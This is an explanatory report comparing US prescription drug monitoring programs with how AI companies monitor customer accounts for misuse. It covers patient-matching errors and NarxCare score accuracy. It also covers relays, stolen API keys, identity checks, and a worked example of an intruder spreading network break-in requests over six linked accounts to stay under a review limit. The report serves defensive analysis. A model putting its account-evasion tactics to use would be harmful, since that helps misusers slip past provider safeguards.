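# Monitoring AI Accounts for Misuse: Lessons from Prescription Drug Monitoring

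## Background on diverted medicines and misused AI access

A prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) is a state database of the controlled-substance prescriptions that pharmacies have dispensed. Doctors, pharmacists and certain officials can search it by patient. All fifty US states run one, largely to expose patterns that a single doctor or pharmacist cannot see, such as a patient who collects the same painkiller from ten prescribers. Companies that sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) models have a similar problem, since a customer can spread a fraud or a computer break-in over hundreds of requests that look ordinary individually. Some of these companies now use account-level monitoring, which means judging a customer by the pattern of requests over time and across linked accounts.

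Prescription drug monitoring programs are much older than AI account monitoring, and researchers have had years to measure their effects on prescribing, overdose deaths and patients in pain. How far that evidence applies to AI depends on how similar the two settings are.

### How legal drugs go astray

A controlled substance is a drug that the government restricts because people may abuse it or come to depend on it. US law sorts these drugs into five schedules based on their medical use, their potential for abuse, and their safety or tendency to cause dependence, according to *The Controlled Substances Act* from the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Under the definitions in Indiana's state guide, *Drug Schedules 1-5*, Schedule I drugs have no accepted medical use, Schedule II drugs have an accepted use but a high potential for abuse that may lead to severe dependence, and Schedule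 III drugs have less potential for abuse. Most of the monitoring research concerns opioids, the family of painkillers that includes morphine, oxycodone and hydrocodone.

Diversion is the movement of a legally made controlled drug to someone with no right to it, or to a use the prescriber did not intend. In doctor shopping, a patient gets overlapping prescriptions from several prescribers who do not know of one another. A pill mill is a clinic that prescribes opioids without properly examining whether patients need them. *Regulating quasi-legal markets*, a study of state laws on pain clinics, describes pill mills as suppliers to illicit markets across the country. *Prescription Drug Diversion*, a study of three US metropolitan areas, also lists theft, forged prescriptions, and trading or borrowing among family and friends as routes of diversion.

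Sharing is by far the most common of these. In the 2024 national survey by SAMHSA, the federal agency for substance use and mental health, 42.3% of people who had misused a prescription pain reliever in the past year said they got the most recent one from a friend or relative, usually for free. Another 40.5% got it through a prescription from one doctor. Dealers and other strangers accounted for 7.6%, prescriptions from more than one doctor for 2.0%, and theft from a clinic, hospital or pharmacy for 1.3%.

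Those numbers may understate the importance of doctor shopping, which the fifty databases were built to detect. The survey counts people rather than pills, and classifies them only by their latest misuse. It also defines misuse broadly enough to include someone who takes an extra tablet of their own medicine for a bad back, and 70.1% of the misusers gave physical pain as their main reason. When the pills came from a friend or dealer, the answers don't show where that person got them. *Early Detection of Prescription Drug Abuse Using Doctor Shopping Monitoring*, which draws on French experience, cites field studies suggesting that doctor shopping may play an important role in supplying the black market.

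McDonald and Carlson (2013), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by “Doctor Shoppers”*, analyzed 146.1 million opioid prescriptions filled in 2008 by about three-quarters of US retail pharmacies. They estimated that 0.7% of buyers were probable doctor shoppers, who averaged 32 prescriptions from 10 prescribers and bought 4% of the total amount of opioids. Griggs, Weiner and Feldman (2015), in *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs*, cite studies that link doctor shopping to a larger share of prescription overdose deaths, between 21% and 32%.

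These averages show why nobody at the counter notices. Thirty-two prescriptions from ten prescribers is about three each, or one every four months, which is unremarkable for a patient with a bad knee. The doctor often has to take the patient's word about any other treatment. If the patient uses several pharmacies and pays cash, no pharmacist or insurer has a complete list of the prescriptions. With a pill mill, the pharmacist sees a valid prescription from a licensed doctor, and only the clinic's total output reveals the problem. The pattern appears only in a record that combines all these sales. Even that record ends at the pharmacy, so it doesn't show when someone gives a pill to a cousin. Griggs and colleagues point out that PDMPs cannot identify many sources of diversion, including patients with one prescriber, theft and falsified prescriptions.

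The 0.7% is an estimate of the base rate, the share of all users who are misusers. A low base rate makes any flag hard to trust, because even a small error rate among the legitimate majority produces many false positives (legitimate users flagged as misusers). These lower precision, the share of flagged users who are misusers.

### From triplicate forms to must-access mandates

New York set up the first monitoring system in 1918. The *PDMP Administrators’ Orientation Guide* (2024), which a federally funded training center produces for the officials who run these programs, describes how it worked. A doctor who prescribed a certain quantity of heroin, cocaine, morphine, opium or codeine had to use a serially numbered blank from the state health department, and the pharmacy had to send the department a copy within 24 hours. New York rescinded the law after three years. California's program has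 run continuously since 1939, longer than any other.

For the next half century the programs ran on paper and covered only Schedule II drugs. In a state with triplicate forms, the doctor wrote on a state-issued sheet with two carbon copies, kept one part and gave the patient the other two. The pharmacist filed one of these and mailed the other to the state, where a clerk entered it in the files. The state might wait up to 30 days for its copy. An investigator building a case against a doctor could tolerate that delay, but it made the records useless to a doctor seeing a new patient. Reason Foundation's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs*, a study from a think tank that wants governments to stop funding PDMPs, also criticizes the delay. Its account of the early history otherwise agrees with the official one, including on the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Whalen v. Roe*, which upheld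 New York's later program against a privacy challenge.

In 1990, Oklahoma began requiring pharmacies to send their data electronically instead of on paper. In 1995, Nevada became the first state to collect records on Schedules II through V. Officials elsewhere already knew that this broader coverage mattered because people had turned to drugs in the schedules that nobody was recording. This is an early example of displacement, in which misuse moves to another place, supplier or product after someone starts monitoring the first one or closes it. Federal grants from 2003 helped the programs spread. States established 27 of them between 2000 and 2010, and Missouri, the last state without a statewide program, began running one in 2023. Pharmacies in all fifty states now report within one business day.

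By then the intended reader of PDMP records had changed from the investigator to the prescriber, but prescribers mostly did not check them. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) reports that only a small share of prescribers created a login where checking was optional. Legislatures responded with must-access mandates, laws that require prescribers to check the PDMP before prescribing certain drugs. Such a law may change behavior in two ways. Doctors may learn something from the record, or they may prescribe less to avoid checking it. The second effect comes from hassle cost, the time and trouble a required check takes regardless of what it reveals.

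The *PDMP Administrators' Orientation Guide* counts five states with mandatory-query laws in 2010 and all fifty, plus the District of Columbia, in 2024. These laws vary widely. Of the ten mandates that Buchmueller and Carey studied, Louisiana's applied only to pain clinics and Oklahoma's only to methadone. Nevada, Delaware and Ohio required a check only when a provider already suspected something, while Kentucky, West Virginia, New Mexico, Tennessee and New York required one in every care setting, regardless of suspicion. According to *Mandatory Query Conditions* (2024), Alabama's medical board requires two checks a year for doses above 30 morphine milligram equivalents (a common scale for comparing opioids) and a check with every prescription above 90. In February 2026, a fifty-state inventory summarized in WorkCompCentral's *WCRI* (2026) found that states still differ on which drugs they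 track.

States acted at different times, so researchers can compare them, and most of the drug evidence uses a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose State A passes a mandate and State B does not. The share of opioid patients with five or more prescribers falls from 2.0% to 1.4% in A and from 1.8% to 1.6% in B over the same years. If, without the mandate, A's share would have fallen by as many points as B's, the mandate's estimated effect is A's fall of 0.6 points minus B's 0.2, or 0.4 points. The estimate depends on that assumption, which researchers test by checking whether the states were moving in parallel before the law, as Buchmueller and Carey did. But the effect of another policy that A adopted at the same time can still be mistaken for an effect of the mandate.

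### How companies sell access to AI

An AI provider runs a model on servers that it owns or rents and charges for the answers. An ordinary customer opens an account, usually with little more than an email address and a payment card, and types into a chat window. Software developers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests to the model. The provider issues them an API key, a long secret string sent with each request that identifies the account to bill.

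A key identifies the paying customer, who may not be the person typing. A firm that sells a tutoring app can send every pupil's questions under one key, and a thief who copies a key looks like its owner to the provider. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an intruder who used a stolen key for roughly three weeks. People may also use a relay, an unauthorized reseller that passes many people's requests to a provider through accounts it controls.

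Businesses often buy access to AI models through a cloud platform rather than directly from the developer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power and also offer other developers' models. The cloud company then has the contract with the customer and may hold the logs, so the developer can know much less about who is using its model. Some business customers also negotiate zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs. This protects trade secrets and medical files, but it also removes the history needed for account-level monitoring.

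The most common safeguard is the request classifier, an automated filter that checks one prompt, answer or exchange at a time. Some people, such as professional security testers, have a good reason to ask for what the filter blocks, so a provider may run a trusted access program that gives vetted users capabilities other users don't get. These measures don't cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without a provider's oversight.

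A request classifier is the right tool for catching a customer who asks outright for a nerve agent recipe, but a poor one for catching a patient intruder. Someone breaking into a company's network might ask for a script that lists the machines on it, then for help with a configuration file, and a day later for a program that copies a database. System administrators ask for all of these things too. The requests amount to a break-in because of their sequence and because the machines belong to somebody else.

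Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. A rival who wants to copy a model's abilities this way may send it a hundred thousand questions about mathematics and programming, none of them objectionable on its own. The evidence of misuse is the volume and breadth of the questions, along with any links between the accounts that send them. Distillation is the form of misuse least like prescription drug misuse because the harm is largely commercial.

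Scams and influence operations also depend on repetition. A single flirtatious message or short opinion about an election is innocent, but not when the same customer has requested thousands of them in the names of invented people. Anthropic lists cyber operations, distillation, scams and influence operations among the seven areas of harm where it disrupted activity between December 2025 and August 2026. It chose the cases it described because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common each kind is.

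### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A single prescription looks harmless to a doctor shopper's tenth doctor, and a single request from a computer break-in looks harmless to a classifier, because the misuse is apparent only across many transactions. The two cases are most alike when a misuser spreads the work over several AI providers, since no provider then has the whole record, just as no single pharmacy does. A prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) solves this problem by collecting reports from every pharmacy in the state. AI companies have only partial equivalents. Anthropic, for example, shares intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", which is far less than pharmacies report to a PDMP.

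An AI provider is both the seller and the monitor. With prescriptions, the pharmacy sells, the state keeps the record and the doctor decides whether to prescribe. Much of the history of prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs) has been a struggle to get doctors to check the state's records. An AI provider that spots a bad pattern in its own logs can close the account the same day, so it needs no equivalent of the must-access mandates that require doctors to check the state's database. But it loses revenue with each customer it bans, and outsiders can't easily tell how hard it looked for misuse.

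An AI provider can see what customers write as well as how much they use the service. A PDMP entry shows the drug, amount, date and people involved, but not whether the patient was in pain. McDonald and Carlson had no diagnoses in their data, which limited their ability to tell suspicious buying from proper treatment. A prompt, however, may name the company under attack. This helps the monitor, but less than it seems to, because users can lie. McDonald and Carlson note that doctor shoppers present false symptoms and sometimes falsified MRI reports, and an intruder can similarly claim to be a licensed security tester. Reading content also intrudes on honest customers in a way that counting tablets does not.

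The substitutes also differ in how dangerous they are and how easy they are to get. Someone who loses access to oxycodone may turn to street pills containing illegally made fentanyl, which is 50 to 100 times stronger than morphine. SAMHSA warns that some users do not know they are taking it. This danger falls on the person whom the monitoring cut off, whereas a scammer's victims are other people. A scammer who loses an account can try another provider, a relay or an open-weight model. Open-weight models are generally less capable than the best models that companies keep on their own servers, so the scammer may end up with a worse tool. But downloading a model is far easier than arranging a drug supply, and once the model is on the scammer's own machine, no provider will see another request. The drug programs' effect on overdose deaths is therefore a poor guide to how an AI ban would affect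 total harm, and their experience of evasion may well understate how quickly AI misusers can move.

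## Recording use and tying it to one person

A monitoring system needs a record of each transaction and a way to tell which transactions belong to the same person. The second is harder, because people share names, birthdays, computers and credit cards, and misusers have good reason to look like several people.

### What a pharmacy sends to the state

When a pharmacy in Mississippi sells a bottle of oxycodone, its software adds an entry to a file for the state's contractor, Bamboo Health. Bamboo Health's *Data Submission Guide for Dispensers* (2026) lists the required fields. The pharmacy identifies itself and the prescriber, mainly by their DEA registration numbers. It gives the patient's name, address, phone number, date of birth and sex. It also reports the drug's product code, the quantity, the number of days the supply should last, the dates the doctor wrote the prescription and the pharmacy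 filled it, the number of refills, and the method of payment.

The format also has fields for a diagnosis, the reason for opioid treatment and the identity of whoever collects the drug, but Mississippi does not require pharmacies to fill them in. The patient's name comes from the pharmacy's files, and the state requires an ID number only in some situations.

Other states collect much the same information. The *Model Prescription Monitoring Program Act* (2026), a template law from the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), has a nearly identical list. All 54 US programs, including those of the District of Columbia and three territories, use some version of the same reporting format, according to PDMP TTAC's *PDMP Policies and Capabilities* (2024), a survey by the programs' training center. Five still used the 2009 version.

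A Mississippi pharmacy must file a "zero report" for any day it sells no monitored drugs, so that officials can tell a day without sales from a missing report. The next-day deadline that now applies in every state is fairly new. In March 2017, according to a map by NAMSDL (2017), an organization that drafted model drug laws for states, Michigan still let pharmacies that reported by mail do so weekly. Rhode Island allowed three business days for drugs other than opioids. Even next-day reporting leaves a gap, since a sale on Friday evening may not reach the database until Monday night. Someone can therefore visit three pharmacies on a Saturday before any of the sales appears in the database.

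### How software merges prescriptions into patients

The United States has no national patient number, so software has to work out which prescriptions belong to the same person. Bamboo Health's *Addressing the Challenge of Accurate Patient-Matching for Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2022) explains how the company does this for the 44 programs it manages. The software first discards unusable entries, such as the phone number 999-999-9999 or an address line in which a clerk typed "Check ID". It then standardizes the remaining names and addresses and builds combinations of details called edges, such as last name, date of birth and phone number. One record can produce more than ten edges, and two records that share any edge count as the same patient.

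If record 1 matches record 2, and record 2 matches record 3, the software puts all three in one file, even if records 1 and 3 don't match each other directly. This lets it follow a John Doe who moves house, starts calling himself Johnny and later changes his phone number. But one wrong match can also merge the long histories of two different people.

The process can fail in two ways. Over-linking puts another person's prescriptions in a patient's file, and under-linking splits one patient's prescriptions across several files. Both terms are from Patel (2019), who worked on an earlier version of the software.

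Bamboo Health's early software allowed for typing errors by tolerating one wrong character in a date of birth. As a result, it merged the records of some fathers and sons who had the same name and birthday, because years such as 1950 and 1980 differ by one digit. The company now tolerates an error only in the last digit of the birth year. Twins remain difficult to tell apart, since a Jayden and a Kayden with the same birthday, address and phone number look like one child whose name was mistyped.

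Such a merger can harm patients. Adam Bruggeman, a surgeon who advises the Texas program, gave the Texas Medical Association an example in 2020. A patient about to have surgery needs a painkiller, but her file contains the prescriptions of another woman with the same name and birthday. She says she has never taken the drugs, and the surgeon concludes she is lying to get more.

In a California study, software more often failed to link one person's records than linked records belonging to different people. In *Comparison of record linkage software for deduplicating patient identities*, Stewart, Crawford and colleagues (2024) ran the state's linkage program and three alternatives on 557,861 identity records, then checked a sample of 720 pairs by hand. The state's program found 73% of the true matches, while the alternatives found between 84% and 95%. At least 93% of the matches each program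 made were correct. The sample contained only pairs that at least one program had matched, so the programs may have missed a larger share of true matches than these figures suggest.

The choice of program also affected how many patients triggered the alert for using at least six prescribers or six pharmacies in six months. With the alternatives, 11% to 27% more patients did. The largest increase came from the program that found 84% of true matches, rather than the two that found 95%, so some of its extra alerts may have come from merging different patients.

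*Comparing person-level matching algorithms to identify risk across disparate datasets* (Ferris, Weiner and colleagues, 2022) applied three matching rules to Maryland's 2015 prescriptions. The loosest rule scored how similar two records were and allowed for nicknames and typing errors. The other two required exact agreement.

| Matching rule | "People" in the database | People with three or more opioid pharmacies | People matched to a fatal opioid overdose |
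|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate match | 1,859,445 | 78,961 | 1,318 |
| Exact name, sex and date of birth | 1,910,741 | 74,073 | 1,167 |
| The same, plus ZIP code | 2,065,019 | 58,138 | 605 |

With the ZIP code added, Maryland seemed to have more patients but far fewer who used several pharmacies, because a patient who moved could be counted as two people. Ferris and colleagues note that this rule cannot follow people who move often or deliberately evade detection. These are among the people a monitoring program most needs to follow. Another reason matched deaths fell is that the researchers used the same rules to link patients to the state's death records.

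The contractor's own error figures are much lower. Bamboo Health, then called Appriss Health, told the Texas Medical Association that 231 of almost 11 million groupings in Texas had needed correction. But that figure includes only errors that somebody noticed and reported. Unlike the surgeon's patient, a doctor shopper whose history is split across three files has no reason to report the error. The Texas figure is therefore of little use for estimating under-linking, which only a check like the one in California can measure.

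### What the prescription database misses

Even perfect matching would leave gaps in the records. Mississippi exempts from reporting drugs that staff give directly to hospital patients and supplies meant to last 48 hours or less. Street purchases and sales or thefts among friends and relatives also go unrecorded. In SAMHSA's *Key Substance Use and Mental Health Indicators in the United States* (2025), 6.9% of people who misused pain relievers had bought the ones they misused most recently from a friend or relative, and 4.0% had taken them from one without asking. Any of those pills sold by a pharmacy would appear in the friend or relative's file.

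If a doctor shopper invents a name and birthday, the matching software starts a new file with a clean history. If the shopper borrows a real person's details, the prescriptions go into that person's file. The software can't detect the borrowed identity because the records agree, so catching it requires someone to check an ID at the counter.

State borders are now a smaller obstacle. The PDMP TTAC survey found that 53 of the 54 programs shared data with at least one other, and 34 shared with every neighbor. Missouri's law did not allow any sharing.

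### What an AI provider records

An AI customer usually gives less personal information than a pharmacy patient does, though some services ask for a phone number as well as an email address and payment card. The provider also gets clues from the connection, including the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the type of device and browser, and the language and time-zone settings.

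The usage log is much more detailed than a prescription file. Each request adds the time, the account or API key, the model and the amount of text, which the provider needs for billing. The log may also contain the prompt and the answer, unless the contract rules out storing them. Because the provider runs the servers, it has no reporting delay. An account can add more entries in an hour than a patient adds to a PDMP in ten years.

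Linking accounts resembles linking prescriptions, with payment cards and devices in place of birthdays and addresses. Some of these clues are much stronger than others. Two accounts that use the same payment card probably belong to one person, family or employer. But accounts that share an IP address may belong to strangers at the same university, or to customers of the same virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes many people's traffic through shared addresses.

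Weak clues become useful when there are many of them. Okta, a company that sells sign-in and identity software, recorded more than 105,000 automated attempts to open accounts at an AI video company. They came from 251 IP addresses, an average of over 400 each, which is far more than a household would make. Some used throwaway email domains, but the most common domain was qq.com, a popular Chinese service whose users are mostly ordinary people. Operators can also hide behind residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections with no history of abuse. According to Okta, Anthropic built a system that looked for account abuse in Asian time zones and has said it will remove it. A time zone can narrow a search, but most of the world's people live in those zones.

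### Why one account is not one person

Relays make accounts especially hard to interpret. Okta investigated one called Poison Claude, which sold access to Anthropic's models for 5% to 15% of the official price. Its operators collected accounts that came with free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers. A buyer paid in cryptocurrency, received a key and changed a setting so that their software sent its requests to the relay instead of to Anthropic. The relay chose an account from its pool, forwarded the request through it and passed back the answer. An unprotected page on the relay's website listed 872 active users.

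A relay sends many buyers' requests through one account and may spread one buyer's requests over many accounts. If the provider links all of the relay's accounts, it has found the relay's operators, but it still has to separate an intruder from hundreds of people who wanted cheap help with their code. The operators could do this more easily because they can see every prompt and which buyer sent it. Buyers include people in countries where the AI companies don't offer their products and people looking for a lower price, so using a relay is weak evidence of any worse intent.

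Theft creates the opposite problem: the account belongs to a real customer, but somebody else is using it. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes how malicious software copies API keys and session tokens from infected computers. A session token is the small file that keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies it can skip the password and any second login step. Kirk's team at Okta examined data stolen from 5,871 computers, which criminals had posted in August 2026. The data included thousands of unexpired tokens for technology and AI companies and dozens of valid API keys. One victim learned of the theft from a $25,000 bill. The provider may notice earlier if an account that usually writes marketing copy in Ohio starts scanning networks from another continent.

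A business account can have thousands of honest users and one who misuses the AI. The provider can ask the business to attach an anonymous code for each user, which separates users' requests without revealing their names. But the provider depends on the business to assign the codes correctly, and a relay posing as a business can make them up. A later section covers what providers should require of such intermediaries.

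### Who has to show identification

An ID check connects an account to a government document. According to Okta, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would check the identity of some new users. *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by June the company was preparing checks for certain consumer uses. Most pharmacy customers will find this procedure stricter than any check at the counter.

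Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* lists three occasions for an identity check: when a user tries to reach certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", and for other safety or legal reasons. The user photographs a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Scans, student cards and digital licenses are not accepted. Users can try several times and then contact the company. Some honest people will lack an acceptable document.

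An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic does not copy them to its own systems but can view them through Persona's, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, but the help page does not specify a period. Anthropic promises not to train its models on the data, but Persona may use it to improve its own fraud prevention.

OpenAI introduced a similar check for developers in April 2025. To use some of its most advanced models through the API, an organization had to provide a person's government ID, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. That limit is a bigger obstacle for a relay that needs hundreds of accounts than for an ordinary business that needs one. Google's cloud service requires new customers to register a payment card, according to Okta. A card is weaker evidence of identity than a passport, but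 requiring one still makes it more expensive to open accounts in bulk.

None of these checks shows who is using the account a week later. A verified user can sell the account or have a session token stolen, just as a patient with a genuine prescription can give the pills away. An ID check still makes each new account more expensive to obtain and gives the provider a strong way to link accounts that use the same document.

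### Sixty requests in six accounts

Suppose an AI provider's staff review any customer who sends more than 30 requests about network administration in a week. An intruder trying to steal a company's database spreads 60 such requests evenly over six accounts.

| Account | Subject of its ten requests |
|---|---|
| 1 | Listing the machines on a network |
| 2 | Settings for a remote-access server |
| 3 | How a login system stores passwords |
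| 4 | Copying a database |
| 5 | Compressing large files and moving them |
| 6 | Deleting old log files |

Every account is well under the limit, and each could belong to a system administrator doing one routine task. But accounts 1, 2 and 3 use the same payment card, accounts 3 and 4 use the same laptop, and accounts 4, 5 and 6 use the same IP address. If the provider chains these links together, as Bamboo Health does with prescriptions, it gets one customer whose 60 requests run, in order, from exploring a network to removing the evidence. If the prompts also name the same company's servers, a reviewer has good reason to act.

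Now suppose the six accounts belong to administrators at six different companies who have never met. They use the same VPN, so their requests come from the same IP address. A provider that links accounts by IP address alone will merge them into one customer with the same 60 requests. The reviewer may notice that the prompts mention six different companies. But careful administrators often remove their employer's name before they paste anything into a chatbot, and then their merged file looks just like the intruder's.

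The provider could protect the administrators by linking accounts only when they share two clues. But it would then also fail to link the intruder's accounts to each other, because each link between them depends on just one clue.

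## Turning a record of use into a flag

Once a monitoring system has put each person's transactions in one file, someone has to decide which files deserve a closer look. The simplest method is to count something, such as the prescribers a patient saw in a year, and flag anyone over a set limit. Software can also combine several counts into a score, or use a language model to judge what a customer wrote. All of these methods flag some honest people, and they often flag far more honest people than misusers.

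### Counting prescribers and pharmacies

NarxCare is software that shows PDMP records to doctors and pharmacists, along with warnings and scores. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023), it flags by default any patient who has had more than five prescribers of controlled substances in 365 days, or more than four pharmacies in 90 days. State officials can replace these limits with their own.

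Researchers define doctor shopping using different limits. *Exploring Opioid Prescription Patterns and Overdose Rates in South Carolina (2017–2021)* defines a doctor shopper as someone with at least four prescribers and four pharmacies within a year. A study of patients in Quebec, *Doctor shopping among chronic noncancer pain patients treated with opioids*, requires only two prescribers and three pharmacies, but the prescriptions must overlap by at least a day. Three invented patients show how the choice of limits affects who is flagged.

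| Patient | NarxCare default | South Carolina rule | Quebec rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has cancer; six prescribers in a year, one pharmacy | Flag | No flag | No flag |
| Gets the same drug from three prescribers and three pharmacies in one week | No flag | No flag | Flag |
| Moved house twice; four prescribers and four pharmacies in a year, with no overlap | No flag | Flag | No flag |

Only the patient in the middle row looks much like a doctor shopper, and only the Quebec rule flags her. She could escape that rule too by waiting for each prescription to run out. Cases like the cancer patient's are a known problem. *Early Detection of Prescription Drug Abuse Using Doctor Shopping Monitoring* warns that counting prescribers may overstate abuse, particularly in cancer and palliative care, where a patient may properly get prescriptions from several doctors in turn. Doctor shopping has no standard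 definition, so estimates of its frequency vary. *The majority of opioid prescriptions in Israel between 2010 and 2020* cites studies with estimates from 1% to 7.5%.

A count can only show that doctor shopping is more or less probable, as McDonald and Carlson say of their own estimate. Other details, such as how patients pay, can help. In their suspicious group, patients who paid cash at least once averaged 15 prescribers, compared with eight for patients whose insurers covered every purchase. But people without insurance also pay cash.

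### How NarxCare calculates a score

A limit can flag a patient with six prescribers but not one with five. A score avoids this sharp cutoff by placing patients on a scale. NarxCare produces three "Narx Scores", for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, each running from 000 to 999.

For the opioid score, the software adds up a patient's prescribers, pharmacies, opioid dose, sedative dose and overlapping prescription days over the past 60 days, six months, one year and two years. It converts each total to a value from 0 to 99, which is roughly the percentage of patients in the state's database with a lower total. It then averages the four periods and gives some factors more weight than others. The manual's example is a patient who has used 15 prescribers and six pharmacies in two years.

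| Factor | Average value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Pharmacies | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Opioid dose | 84 | 3 | 252 |
| Sedative dose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlapping days | 57 | 2 | 114 |
| Total | | 8 | 504 |

Dividing 504 by 8 gives 63. The last digit of the score is the number of opioid prescriptions the patient currently has, which is two, so the score is 632.

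Dose accounts for half of the weight. A patient with the highest opioid dose in the state would get 37 from that factor alone (99 × 3 ÷ 8), or a score in the 370s, without seeing a second doctor. About 78% of patients score below 200. Bamboo Health expects patients who take large amounts in line with medical guidelines, from one prescriber and one pharmacy, to score between 200 and 500. A patient who takes little but uses many prescribers also scores in the middle of the scale. A careful cancer patient and a doctor shopper can therefore get the same score, and the manual tells clinicians to look at the prescriptions behind it.

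NarxCare also has an Overdose Risk Score, which has the same range but is calculated differently. Bamboo Health matched the records of more than 5,000 people who had died of accidental overdoses with those of 500,000 patients of the same age and sex who had not. It then used logistic regression to find the combination of nine prescription measures that best separated the two groups. The opioid dose over the past year has the most weight, at 25% to 30% of the total.

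### How accurate the scores are

A test's sensitivity is the percentage of people with the problem whom it flags. Its specificity is the percentage of people without the problem whom it doesn't flag, so a specificity of 99% means a false-positive rate of 1%.

*Validation and threshold identification of a prescription drug monitoring program* (Cochran, Brown and colleagues, 2021) compared the opioid Narx Score with a World Health Organization questionnaire about substance use. The participants were adults collecting opioids at 19 pharmacies. Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2022) reports that there were 1,523 of them, in Ohio and Indiana. For 17.2% of participants, the score indicated moderate or high risk but the questionnaire indicated low risk. For 13.4%, the reverse was true. Both measures indicated low risk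 for 37%. These figures imply that the score has a sensitivity of about 71% and a specificity of about 68%, if people answered the questionnaire honestly.

Cochran and colleagues also report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.70. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the problem scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Suppose three misusers score 9, 7 and 4, and four honest users score 6, 3, 2 and 1. The misuser scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of a misuser and an honest user, all except the 4 against the 6, so the AUC is 11/12, or 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. An AUC of 0.70 means that the score puts three pairs in ten in the wrong order.

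The same study also reports a much higher accuracy of 86.5%, which counts the 17.2% as successes because many of these patients had pain that needed attention. Counting them this way makes sense if a flag leads to a conversation about pain, but not if it leads a pharmacist to refuse the prescription.

For the Overdose Risk Score, Bamboo Health reports a sensitivity of 57%, a specificity of 81% and a precision of 75%. These numbers are consistent only if half of the people in the sample died of an overdose. In a group of 100 people who died and 100 who didn't, the score would flag 57 of the first hundred and 19 of the second, so 57 of the 76 people flagged, or 75%, would have died. The precision therefore doesn't mean that three out of four patients flagged in practice will die of an overdose.

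The manual's own table of patients gives a very different result. Of the 75,898 people who scored 300 or more, 2,470 had died, a precision of 3.3%. Even among the 224 who scored 800 or more, only 32 had died. Bamboo Health chose to compare each death with about a hundred other patients, so about 1% of the people in the table had died. If overdose deaths are rarer than that among ordinary patients, the precision for them is lower.

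The score did worse when Bamboo Health tested it on about 400 deaths in another state. It flagged 63% of the people who had died and 59% of those who hadn't (sensitivity 63%, specificity 41%). Flagging patients at random would have worked almost as well. The company points out that illegal opioids, which no PDMP records, had become a much larger cause of death by then. It also says a newer version of the score performs better.

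Outside researchers Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to reproduce the original results by rebuilding the model from its published description and running it on California's PDMP and on a national set of insurance claims. The rebuilt model's precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, compared with the reported 0.75. They suggest that Bamboo Health may have used undisclosed inputs or processing steps, and they caution that they were predicting different outcomes (addiction treatment in one dataset and diagnosed opioid problems in the other).

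Much of that gap may come from how common the outcome was in each group. About 1% of the California patients had it, compared with about 11% of the insurance patients. Bamboo Health's own figures for sensitivity and specificity give an expected precision of about 3% in the first group and 27% in the second. Both are within the range that Wang and colleagues found, so no other factor is needed to explain their result.

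Epic, which makes medical records software, offers a competing score for the risk of opioid abuse or overdose, and it has the same problem. *External validation of Epic's risk of opioid abuse and overdose model* (Hooker, Rossom and colleagues, 2026) followed 704,764 primary care patients for a year. The score's AUC was 0.815, considerably better than the opioid Narx Score achieved in the pharmacies. But only 0.3% of the patients were diagnosed with opioid use disorder or had an overdose. The model labeled 185 of these 2,362 people high-risk, along with 2,480 others. It therefore missed 92% of the people it was meant to find, and 93% of the patients it flagged had neither outcome that year.

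### Why ill patients score high

In the pharmacy study, the patients whose risk the Narx Score overestimated were more likely to be disabled, in poor health or in severe pain. *Admission NarxCare Narcotic Scores Are Associated With Increased Odds of Readmission* similarly found that knee replacement patients who were less healthy before surgery had higher scores. This is to be expected, since the formula gives half its weight to dose, and people in severe pain tend to take more painkillers and see more doctors.

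Treatment for addiction can also raise the Overdose Risk Score. Buprenorphine, which doctors prescribe for opioid addiction, is itself an opioid, and the formula adds it to the patient's total dose. Bamboo Health warns clinicians about this.

Some of these scores may accurately reflect a patient's risk of overdose and still mislead people about whether she is misusing her medication. A patient on a large dose can be at risk even if she takes every tablet as prescribed. A doctor who treats her score as a safety warning might prescribe an overdose antidote, while a pharmacist who treats it as a sign of diversion might turn her away. A later section covers what happens to patients who are turned away.

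Bamboo Health responds in its *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* that nobody should deny a patient medication solely because of a score, that the Overdose Risk Score "does not predict" whether a patient will overdose, and that clinicians must use their own judgment. The company denies that the system is a black box, saying that it gives clients the inputs and weights. It also says that the analysis excludes race, insurance and payment method, and that about 90% of patients have an Overdose Risk Score below 400.

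The published manual supports the point about inputs and weights. The denial of prediction is harder to accept, because the manual describes the Overdose Risk Score as an indicator of the likelihood of an accidental overdose death. The *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019) even advertised "Predictive Risk Scores" that might draw on medical claims and criminal justice data. Bamboo Health now says that NarxCare has never contained such data. Both statements could be true if the company offered the option and no state took it.

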